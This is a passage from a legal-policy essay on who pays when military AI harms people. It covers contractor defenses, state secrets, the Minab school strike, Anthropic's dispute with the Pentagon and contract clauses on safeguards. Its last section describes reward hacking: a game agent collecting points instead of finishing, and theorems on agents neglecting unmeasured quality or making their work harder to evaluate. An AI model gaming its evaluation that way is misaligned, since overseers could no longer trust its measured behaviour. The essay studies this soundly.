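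International law is stricter with states than American tort law is, at least on paper. A state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Albader (2023) argues in *Exploring the Application of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* that the acts of a state's armed forces are always attributable to it, including when an autonomous weapon malfunctions. The state might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event or irresistible force beyond its control that makes it materially impossible to meet the obligation. The plea fails if the state was neglectful, even if the harm was an accident. In 1906, French officers at firing practice accidentally killed an American on a passing ship, and France had to pay.

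A state also cannot use the plea if it helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. An army that sent the detector into a dust storm without testing it in those conditions could hardly call the dust an irresistible force. It is less clear whether the shooting was a breach at all. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and requires precautions, but lawyers disagree about how it treats an honest and reasonable mistake.

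Even a strong claim of this kind belongs to the victim's state, and the victim cannot readily bring it. The passengers would have to persuade their government to take up the claim, which lawyers call *espousal*, and the government could then settle or drop it for its own reasons. Espousal sometimes leads to payment. Iran brought a case over Flight 655 to the International Court of Justice and dropped it in February 1996 after the United States agreed to pay, according to AeroXplorer's *Remembering Iran Air Flight 655*. Judge Kleinfeld wrote in a separate opinion in *Koohi* that the United States had already paid money to passengers' estates by 1992, while deliberately not acknowledging any wrongdoing.

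The United States has also used espousal for its own citizens. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. Iraq later paid more than $27 million for the families, roughly $730,000 for each death. Many of the families also wanted to know why the ship's defenses had not stopped the missiles.

### When the specification is a secret

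The *Stark* carried the Phalanx, an automated gun that the Navy uses as a last defense against missiles. *Feres* kept the families from suing the Navy, so they sued General Dynamics and other companies that had built the ship's weapons. The administrator of one sailor's estate alleged that the companies had carelessly designed, built, tested and marketed those weapons. One count accused General Dynamics of testing reliability negligently and concealing the results, according to the US District Court for the District of Connecticut in *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics*.

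The government then intervened and asserted the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it keep sensitive national security information out of a civil case. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces the doctrine to two Supreme Court decisions, from 1876 and 1953. The 1953 case, *United States v. Reynolds*, arose from the crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians asked for the accident report, and the Court let the Air Force withhold it without showing it to a judge. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment. This is a reason to be wary of how much courts defer to these claims.

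In the *Stark* litigation, the Secretary of the Navy listed what had to stay secret, including the specification's requirements for the radars' resistance to jamming and test results revealing uncorrected deficiencies in the ship's electronic warfare equipment. Someone alleging a defect would want to see those test results.

In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the estate's suit. The court said that to win, the estate would have to establish what the Phalanx and the other weapons were "supposed to do," whether the crew had tried to use them, and whether they had failed because of the companies' negligence. All the evidence on those points was classified. The estate asked to gather evidence from other sources, but the court thought it would find nothing more reliable than "dockside rumor."

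A larger group of families alleged that the Phalanx was defective and that its builders had fraudulently hidden the defects. They filed 2,500 pages of material they said was already public, including statements from the *Stark*'s former captain and former General Dynamics employees, and eleven congressional reports. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1992), the Fifth Circuit accepted that this was substantial evidence of problems, "or even wrongdoing," in the production and testing of the Phalanx. It still dismissed the case because the documents described the system's general limits, and the families needed proof that it was meant to destroy this missile in these circumstances.

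The judges added that the case would have failed even with enough public evidence, because witnesses who knew secrets might reveal them under cross-examination. They also recounted that Navy investigators had blamed the captain's failure to recognize the threat, poor watchkeeping, unready weapons, and the failure to use radar to warn off the jet. No court decided whether a defect in the Phalanx also contributed.

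In 2008 secrecy protected Raytheon, the manufacturer of the Patriot missile system, from a lawsuit over a Navy pilot's death, though the company said it wanted to use the system's specification. On April 2, 2003, a Patriot missile struck Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 over Iraq and killed him. His widow sued Raytheon, alleging that the system mistook American and allied aircraft for enemy missiles alarmingly often and that the company had known this before he died.

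Raytheon replied that the Army knew how well the Patriot could identify targets, had set acceptable limits for that ability and had deployed the system anyway. It blamed the Army's operators for not following procedures. It also said that a surveillance aircraft had correctly tracked White's jet as friendly, but that the military had chosen not to integrate the Patriot with the rest of its air defenses. Raytheon said it needed three things to prove a government contractor defense: the specifications, evidence that the Patriot conformed to them, and records of what the Army knew. These closely match the three requirements in *Boyle*. The Secretary of the Army claimed the privilege over the technical information, including how natural phenomena degrade the Patriot's performance.

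In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), Judge Stearns of the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts accepted that the family could make out a case from public information. But he dismissed the suit because he saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing secrets. He relied on the parties' filings and a classified statement from the Secretary. He did not decide whether the Army had approved the design that failed, or whether the Patriot conformed to it.

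That outcome reverses the usual burden of proof. *Boyle* requires the builder to prove its defense, but Raytheon won without proving anything about approval, because the documents that might have settled the question were secret. In some courts, a judge guards against this by studying the secret material and deciding whether the defense is valid before dismissing a case. Judge Stearns quoted a ruling that calls for this review, but he concluded only that Raytheon could not present a fair defense.

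The manufacturer had two protections in another friendly-fire case, *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993). Families of Marines killed by a Maverick missile in the 1991 Gulf War sued Hughes Aircraft, which made the missile. The US District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the suit, first because federal law displaced it. The government also claimed the state secrets privilege over the missile's capabilities and the tactics of the aircraft that carried it.

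*Hencely* changes only the first of these protections. A court that refuses to displace the bus passengers' claim could still find that they cannot prove it without military secrets. The army has good reason to classify the weakness that injured them, because an enemy who learned that the detector fails in dust would move in dust. If the clear-weather contract were public and the results of later trials were secret, the passengers could show that nobody had promised performance in dust, but not that the builder knew how badly the detector performed in it.

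### The Abu Ghraib verdict and its reversal

Foreign victims once persuaded an American jury to hold a military contractor liable, though the case concerned interrogation, not equipment. Three Iraqis held at Abu Ghraib prison sued CACI, which supplied interrogation services there. In November 2024 the jury found CACI liable for conspiring to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, and awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages. The verdict came after 16 years of litigation and an earlier trial in which the jury failed to agree. The men's lawyers describe the case in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) as the only lawsuit by victims of torture after September 11, 2001, to reach trial.

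The award no longer stands. The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims for violations of international law in federal court. *Sosa*, which also barred claims against the government for injuries abroad, had left room under the statute for a few modern human rights claims. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026, but in June the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under the statute. The ruling left untouched only the three offenses that English law recognized in the eighteenth century: violating safe conducts, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

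The Iraqis argued that what CACI had done corresponded to piracy. On August 28, 2026, the Fourth Circuit reversed the verdict in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The dismissal is without prejudice, so it does not itself prevent a new suit, but *Cisco* rules out the same claims.

The Abu Ghraib suit originally also included claims under state tort law. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*, five appeals reduced 20 claims to the two that the jury heard, both under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. *Cisco* then eliminated those two, leaving no claim to support the award.

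Losing the statute matters less to someone injured by a faulty product than to victims of torture. An accidental misidentification was never a promising claim under it, because careless software design is not one of the grave wrongs that courts accepted after *Sosa*. The bus passengers would instead sue the builder under ordinary tort law, and *Cisco* does not bar such suits. The *Cisco* plaintiffs are now arguing that their state-law claims can continue in federal court, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

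### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Reports of the number killed range from about 150 to 175 people, most of them children. News organizations, citing American officials, have reported that the United States carried out the strike.

American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to select targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture, then helps commanders choose targets and weapons. Since late 2024, Maven had also included Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

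The accounts agree that old information played a part. The school had once belonged to a military base, and according to a preliminary military assessment reported by Klare, American intelligence maps did not show that it had been converted to civilian use. The assessment also found that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Klare concluded in May that AI's role was unclear. Media reports and an analysis summarized in heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* suggest that Maven used an outdated database entry that nobody had checked, and that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role.

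A later Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to the software. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Overreliance describes how people used the system, so it doesn't establish that Maven had a defect or failed to meet its specification.

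Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and that a human makes the final decision (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026).

The military opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the results in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

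*Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reported on November 22 that the government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. This is Iran's own account, and it does not establish that any family has sued Palantir or Anthropic.

A tort suit against the United States in an American court would face the exceptions for combat and for injuries abroad. In a European court, it would face the rule that one state's courts generally cannot judge another state's military acts. The International Court of Justice applied that rule in 2012 even to German atrocities in the Second World War.

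Neither obstacle would directly protect a company. A family that sued one would have to show that the company's actions, and not only an old entry in a government database, led to the strike. It might argue that targeting software should warn its users when a record is years out of date. The family would need to know whether the contract required such a warning, whether anyone had tested for it, and what the officers saw on their screens that morning. The government could claim that all of this information is a state secret.

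## How well do these rules fit the way the military buys AI?

The government contractor defense suits a product like the Osprey's engine separator. Navy engineers could study its design, inspectors could compare the delivered part with the drawing, and the part stayed the same after delivery. AI systems differ on all of these points. Koesters and Lemons predicted three of the resulting difficulties: functional specifications, probabilistic conformity and a builder that knows more than the buyer. A model may also change after the government accepts it, which older equipment rarely did unless someone took it into a workshop.

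### Specifications that describe functions

Approval under *Boyle* depends on real review, but government engineers often can't examine the most important part of an AI system because the builder keeps it secret. *Compliance by Design II* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a West Point center on the law of war, notes that many commercial products for autonomous combat systems rely on proprietary algorithms, which limits how closely the government can examine them.

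The builder may not have a complete description either. Koesters and Lemons compare an AI system with a fighter aircraft, whose list of parts is long but finite. An AI system may include training data of uncertain origin, a model licensed from another company, and open-source software that depends on thousands of other packages. An army engineer who signed a list of the vehicle detector's components might be approving some that nobody at the company had checked.

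The government can still specify some parts of an AI system in detail. The Air Force is developing drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside crewed jets, and in April 2026 it asked for nearly $1 billion to buy the first group. It owns a standard architecture that defines how the aircraft connects to the software that flies the mission, so that the same aircraft can run software from several companies. If one of these drones crashed because of a flaw in a required interface, the software company could blame the government's design. If the software mistook a civilian aircraft for a military one, the interface standard would do little to help the company, because *Snell* requires an official to have considered the feature that failed.

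### What a score of 96 percent can hide

The vehicle detector's test set contained no dust, but adding a few dusty images might not have exposed the problem. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in the test had been in dust, and the detector had produced these results:

| Condition | Vehicles in the test | Vehicles found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 980 | 954 | 97.3% |
| Dust | 20 | 6 | 30% |
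| All images | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |

The contract requires 950, so the detector passes with ten vehicles to spare. It would have passed even if it had missed every vehicle in the dust.

The overall score holds only if dust is as rare in use as it was in the test. In a windy month when 30 percent of the vehicles were in dust, the detector would find about 77 percent of all vehicles. A crew working entirely in dust would get the right answer only about 30 percent of the time, and even that figure is unreliable because it comes from just 20 vehicles. By the usual statistical standard, the detector's true score in dust could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. The army would need to test more than 300 vehicles in dust to estimate it to within five percentage points.

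Luck also affects whether a system is found to conform. A detector that finds 94.5 percent of vehicles in the long run falls short of the requirement but would pass about one in four tests of this size.

Every copy of the detector is identical to the version the army accepted, so an expert would find no defective part, and the builder can point to the 5 percent of errors that the contract tolerated. The passengers can reply that the army accepted an error rate without deciding which errors were acceptable. Mistaking a truck for a slightly different truck counts the same in the score as mistaking a bus for a military target. The builder would probably win on conformity but lose on approval, because nobody in the army had judged whether mistaking a bus for a target was an acceptable risk.

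### Who knows how the system fails

*Boyle*'s duty to warn the government is a heavier burden for AI builders because they normally know much more than the buyer. Toh and Gledhill (2025) write in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that technology contractors often give the military little information about how they train and refine their AI. A builder that tests its model heavily and hears from other customers will accumulate a long record of failures, each of which could be a danger it should have reported.

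The same record can support a False Claims Act suit. Koesters and Lemons expect such suits over statements about accuracy, how often a model invents information, and human control of the system. The government can't easily check these statements, and a former employee who has seen the internal results can dispute them more easily than an outsider.

A general-purpose model can reverse the gap in knowledge between the company and the military. The company that trained the model knows its general weaknesses, but may know very little about what soldiers do with it on a classified network. Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude's role at Minab is an example. The company may know that its model handles outdated records badly, while only the army knows that the records it is supplying are outdated. Each side could then truthfully tell a court that it had not known of the danger.

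### Software that changes after acceptance

Weapons reviews traditionally dealt with software that did not change once a weapon was in service, according to the Lieber Institute. Companies now send updates remotely, which makes it harder to keep the review records current.

If the builder retrained the detector three months after acceptance, and the crew fired on the bus three months after that, a court would have to ask whether anyone in the army had approved the version the crew was using. The builder might argue that the update was minor and didn't change the relevant part of the design. This is harder to show for a neural network than for a helicopter, because retraining on one kind of image can change how the network handles others. Without a new review, the army's signed approval might cover only the earlier version.

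The army might also change the software itself. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes an August 2025 Pentagon guide on intellectual property in AI systems, meant to help contracting officers obtain the rights to maintain and upgrade a system throughout its life, in some cases without the original company. If army engineers retrained the detector before the shooting, the builder could say that someone else had made the version that failed. The passengers would then have to show that the weakness already existed at delivery. Otherwise they would be left with a claim against the government, which has immunity.

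In April 2026, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched among mission software from Applied Intuition, Accelint and Northrop Grumman during a three-hour flight. If an aircraft like this hurt someone, investigators would first have to establish whose software was in control, and then whether the handover had caused the mistake. Flight logs might show whose software was in control, but the three companies could blame one another for a failed handover, and the government's own interface standard could also be the cause.

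### How the military buys AI

A standard federal contract gives the builder the best chance of documenting its defense, because it produces a written specification, inspection records and a signed acceptance form. Trope points out that the standard disputes clause also requires a contractor to keep working while a disagreement is pending. A builder ordered to deliver a version it considers dangerous must therefore usually deliver it and seek money later. If the builder had warned the army in writing and the army had repeated the order, the file would contain nearly everything *Boyle* requires.

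The military buys much of its newer technology through *other transaction agreements*, which fall outside the standard procurement rules and have terms set mostly by negotiation. Congress authorized the military's research arm to use them in the 1990s and later extended that authority to the whole Defense Department. Awards grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Gledhill cite. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the statute governing ordinary contract disputes doesn't apply to these agreements, and that the two sides have whatever termination rights and remedies they negotiated. A builder therefore can't assume that it has the standard protections, such as the clause limiting its liability for damaged government property.

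*Boyle* does not exclude these agreements, because its test depends on whether the United States approved a specification, not on the type of contract. But the agreements appeal to AI companies partly because they avoid fixed specifications. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that they prefer flexible, negotiated contracts, with room to revise the product, to fixed requirements. A flexible contract could help a builder in court if army engineers examined each version and recorded why they accepted it, much as they did with the Chinook's engine controls. It could also leave the builder without an approved design. The Army's IVAS headset, which had an unmeasured standard of user acceptance, came from an other transaction agreement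 worth up to $22 billion.

Other AI systems reach the military as commercial products. Congress has extended that category to cover products "of a type" that businesses or the public ordinarily use, even if a company developed the product mainly for the military. The Army's licenses for Palantir's Maven software and the autonomous underwater drones that Anduril sells to the Navy both fall into it. Commercial status mainly exempts the seller from justifying its prices with certified data. It doesn't settle a tort case, but an injured person could use it as evidence. A company that told the Army it was selling an ordinary commercial product will have trouble persuading a judge that military judgment shaped the design, as the asbestos manufacturers found.

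The label can also mislead. Toh and Gledhill doubt that the public could buy Maven or the drones in their military form, because the companies customize them to handle classified information or carry weapons. If the Army specified those features in detail, Palantir might have a defense for them but not for the rest of the software.

The military can also buy a model as part of another company's product. Palantir, which has supplied Claude as part of Maven, acts as an *integrator*, a company that combines several companies' technology and sells the result. Tillipman notes that the rules for using the model may then be spread over several contracts, so the developer's own agreement with the government may not determine how the model is used in the field. Subcontractors can use the *Boyle* defense, as Honeywell and Goodrich did in *Getz*, but they won because the Army had studied their components.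 If Army engineers examined the integrator's screens and databases but treated the model as a finished part, the model's developer would have little evidence to support that defense. The integrator might have to answer for the whole system. It might also be unable to recover its losses from the developer, because licenses for these models often disclaim warranties.

### Buying a model as it is, or ordering a change

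A general-purpose model that the military buys without changes resembles the helicopter ordered by model number in *Boyle*. The company chose the training data and safeguards and sells the same model to other customers. Testing the model before purchase may not help the company much, because an official can measure its performance without deciding how it should work. The company would probably have to defend its design under ordinary tort law.

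The builder's position could improve if the government ordered it to remove a safeguard. Suppose the vehicle detector would not label anything a military target until a second image confirmed it. The army finds this too slow and orders the builder to remove the check. Later, in dust, the crew fires on the bus, which a second image would have shown clearly. The passengers argue that a reasonable builder would have kept the check. The builder answers that the contract prohibited it, and that state law cannot require what a federal contract forbids. This defense fits even the strictest wording of *Hencely*, because the government ordered the removal that the passengers are challenging.

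No court has tested this argument, and it would have limits. The passengers could still base their claim on the lack of dust in the training data, because the army ordered the builder only to remove the second-image check. The builder would also have to show that it had disclosed what it knew about the danger of removing the check. And the order would have to be specific. A clause letting the army use the software for any lawful purpose doesn't require the builder to remove anything. A builder that removed a safeguard because of such a clause would be in a similar position to the contractor at the New Orleans levees, which made its own choices under loose instructions.

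### The dispute over "any lawful use"

That distinction matters because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon officials in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Vendors would have to give up any restriction on military use that the law did not already impose. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Tillipman reads those words as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. That wording would help a builder more than "any lawful use" if a contract repeated it, because the builder could then argue that a model with a built-in refusal would have breached the contract.

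Anthropic signed a two-year other transaction agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. It refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to exclude a company from defense work. He formally did so on March 3 under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

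Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon later hurt someone, its builder could cite that statement to show that the government already knew of the general danger. But the statement would not excuse a builder that knew of a more specific fault and did not disclose it.

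The two challenges had opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims on August 27. She held that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's evidence for its actions "slim." On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

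The appeals court judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The majority held that it doesn't, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*," as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had been concerned with deceptive sabotage. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on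 November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

The appeals court's decision makes it riskier for a company to keep a safeguard that the Pentagon dislikes, though neither ruling decided who pays when a model injures someone. A company that removed a safeguard to avoid exclusion might later tell a jury that it had no real choice. That pressure would be weaker evidence than an order to remove that specific safeguard. Even with such an order, a company should not expect the government to repay what it spends on injury claims, because the makers of Agent Orange sought that kind of repayment in *Hercules* and lost.

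At oral argument, Judge Neomi Rao, who later voted with Katsas, called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If judges see a model that way, its builder will find it harder to convince them that an official reviewed and approved its design.

The Pentagon has a serious argument too, because a safeguard can itself hurt people. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued for the America First Policy Institute that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. If a builder's own filter shut down the detector during an attack and soldiers died, the builder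 could hardly say the government had chosen the filter. Giving the Pentagon control over uses at least makes clear who decided, though injured people usually cannot sue the Pentagon.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. The published language permits "any lawful use" and refers to existing laws and policies on subjects such as autonomous weapons and surveillance, which leaves the Pentagon to interpret most of the limits. On March 2, after public criticism, OpenAI announced amendments, including a ban on intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI did not say whether the deal was a standard contract, an other transaction agreement or something else.

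OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud and that it would keep control of what it calls its safety stack, including software that checks whether users are crossing OpenAI's limits. This makes the arrangement look more like a continuing service than the sale of a helicopter. If that software failed and someone was hurt, the injured person could compare OpenAI with Fluor, which had to defend its own supervision of a worker. If the Pentagon had ordered OpenAI to switch the software off, OpenAI could say it had followed an order.

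Tillipman points out that the published terms don't resolve what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. The answer could decide an injury case. If the contract lets OpenAI block a lawful request, the company is free to add the safeguard, like the air conditioner maker in *Boyle*. If the contract forbids blocking, OpenAI has a much better defense.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs for federal agencies, proposed a stronger term. Its March 2026 draft clause would have given the government a license to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of the company's discretionary policies. If the second provision had survived, a builder could have pointed to a federal contract term that prohibited a class of safeguards. GSA removed both provisions in June, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues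 a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports.

GSA issued the final clause in the fall as a change to its own purchasing rules, with an effective date of October 19 and formal rulemaking to follow. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that contractors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or performance. The government may test the model and suspend its use at any time. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

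The seven-day notice would probably matter most after an injury, because it creates a dated record of what the builder knew and whom it told. If an agency received a notice and kept using the model, the builder could show that it had disclosed the danger. An injured person could also ask why a builder had sent no notice. If the government ends the contract for cause, the clause limits what the contractor owes for decommissioning the system to 25 percent of the order's value, but that limit does not cover injury claims.

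### Faster buying and less independent testing

In 2025 the Pentagon made major staffing cuts at the office that oversees operational testing, which is done to determine whether a weapon works in combat conditions. Developmental testing is done earlier, to find design flaws while the builder can still fix them. Toh and Gledhill describe a proposal in that year's Senate defense bill for an alternative route that would blur the distinction between the two kinds of testing and rely heavily on companies to test their own products. Other sections of the bill would have let the military order some new technology in large quantities without a prototype stage, and would have treated everything sold by "nontraditional" defense contractors as commercial. The administration's rewrite of federal procurement rules also favors commercial products.

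Supporters say these changes improve efficiency and the old process keeps useful technology away from soldiers. Bowne's research partly supports them, since the AI firms in that study found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. Hegseth went further in his January memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Delay can kill, as the late Patriot correction at Dhahran showed. But that is a reason to correct known faults quickly, and someone has to measure a system's behavior to find its faults.

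Toh and Gledhill found little evidence that testing requirements cause the long delays in military purchasing. Former acquisition officials have instead traced many delays to too little testing. By October 2025, seven years and $1.5 billion after the first IVAS award, the Army still had not chosen a working prototype of the headset. One program can't show that more testing generally saves time, but it does show that a flexible agreement can be slow too. Retired military leaders have also warned that cutting testing staff may lead to more failures in battle. For a product like the vehicle detector, operational testers are the people most likely to try the software over a dusty road before a crew has to rely on it there.

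Less testing could both help and hurt people who sue builders. A builder has a weaker *Boyle* defense if the government barely examined its design, so cutting the number of government reviewers could expose builders to more lawsuits. But plaintiffs would also lose evidence, because an independent test report may be the clearest proof that a weakness existed and that someone knew about it.

Relaxed testing rules would help the government most directly. Under *Berkovitz*, the exception for discretionary decisions does not cover an official who skips a mandatory test. If the rules instead left testing to an officer's judgment, the government would probably be immune for the same omission.

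## Do specification-compliance defenses reward builders for gaming the specification?

If no binding rule makes the army test the vehicle detector in dust, the builder has to decide whether to pay for that test, which depends partly on what a failure in dust would cost the company. A specification-compliance defense lowers that cost, so it may encourage the kind of behavior OpenAI saw from its AI agent in a boat-racing game, which collected points instead of finishing the race.

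In this comparison, the specification corresponds to the objective that programmers write for an AI system, and the acceptance test to the reward. The builder corresponds to the optimizer, the training process that searches for whatever earns the most reward. The omitted condition is the gap between what the test measures and what the buyer wants. The army wanted a detector that works wherever its crews fly, but it paid the builder for a score on clear-weather images.

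The builder gets paid for passing the acceptance test whether or not it has a defense against injury claims, so it is already tempted to work only toward the test. Liability for injuries is a separate incentive that can cover conditions the contract left out, because a jury can ask whether a reasonable company would have tested in dust. A defense weakens that incentive, which is one of the few things that counteract the temptation.

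### Why effort goes to what the buyer measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why people with several tasks neglect the ones that are hard to measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the result to AI and repeats its best-known example. If a school pays teachers by standardized test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. In a similar example, a garage that pays mechanics per repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs their cars need.

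By this reasoning, if the army tried to improve the detector by offering a bonus for every point above 95 percent, the builder's engineers would have even more reason to work on clear-weather images and even less time for dust.

A contractor can also neglect quality by cutting costs. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997) models this problem, using prisons as its main example. In the model, a private contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it has too strong an incentive to make cuts that lower quality without breaching the contract. A prison company might hire cheaper, less experienced guards. The detector's builder might cancel the flights that would have collected dusty images and still deliver a conforming product. The same freedom gives a private contractor more reason to look for improvements, so the model isn't an argument against contracting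 in general. Whether contracting is a good choice depends partly on how much unmeasured quality the savings destroy.

Better drafting can't close every gap. Economists call a contract complete if it sets out what each side must do in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop. They argue that AI designers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons, and that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

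Several of those reasons could explain the missing dust requirement. The army may never have thought of dust, or it may have decided that collecting the images would cost too much. It may have found no way to define "heavy dust" that an inspector could check, or it may have planned to add the requirement to a later version. The army is more to blame in some of these cases than in others, but the builder's incentive is the same in all of them because its payment depends only on the clear-weather score.

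### A theorem about unmeasured quality

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn Holmström and Milgrom's argument into a theorem about AI agents. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited effort to spend. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior in place of the designer's real aims. If a dimension of quality has weight *w* for the designer and the evaluation rewards it with weight *r*, the agent acts as if its weight were:

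- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers that dimension, and
- (1 − λ)*w* if it doesn't.

They prove that, with diminishing returns to effort, the agent generally puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than the designer wants. The designer ends up worse off than if the agent had divided the same effort in the best way.

For example, suppose the designer gives performance in clear weather and performance in dust a weight of 1 each, the evaluation rewards only clear weather, also with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent then acts as if clear weather had a weight of 1 and dust a weight of 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the ideal division of effort is half and half, but the agent puts 80 percent into clear weather and 20 percent into dust. If λ rises to 0.9, dust gets about 1 percent.

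The theorem requires λ to be greater than zero. An agent that fully shared the designer's aims would divide its effort correctly however narrow the test was, so the proof does not show that every incomplete test leads to gaming. The theorem is also about AI agents, and its model does not include companies, courts or lawsuits, though liability would be easy to add. The prospect of paying for accidents in dust would act like extra weight on the unmeasured dimension, and a defense would remove some of that weight.

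Wang and Huang's second theorem covers agents that use many tools. Each tool and each pair of interacting tools adds something to check. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator who can run five checks per tool could cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang prove that the covered share falls toward zero as tools are added, provided the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They also say that the distortion of effort grows, but they rely on their first theorem for this, which as stated establishes only that some distortion exists. Someone testing a system like Maven, which merges several kinds of intelligence, has the same difficulty with combinations.

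They also offer two conjectures, with only partial analysis. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent might find it worthwhile to make its own work harder to evaluate. The second is that if this change were sharp enough, a more capable agent could leave its designer worse off than a weaker one. A company can influence its own evaluation without crossing any such threshold. Sikorsky and Honeywell both helped write the specifications for their products, although nothing in those cases suggests that either company weakened a test in doing so.

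### A worked example

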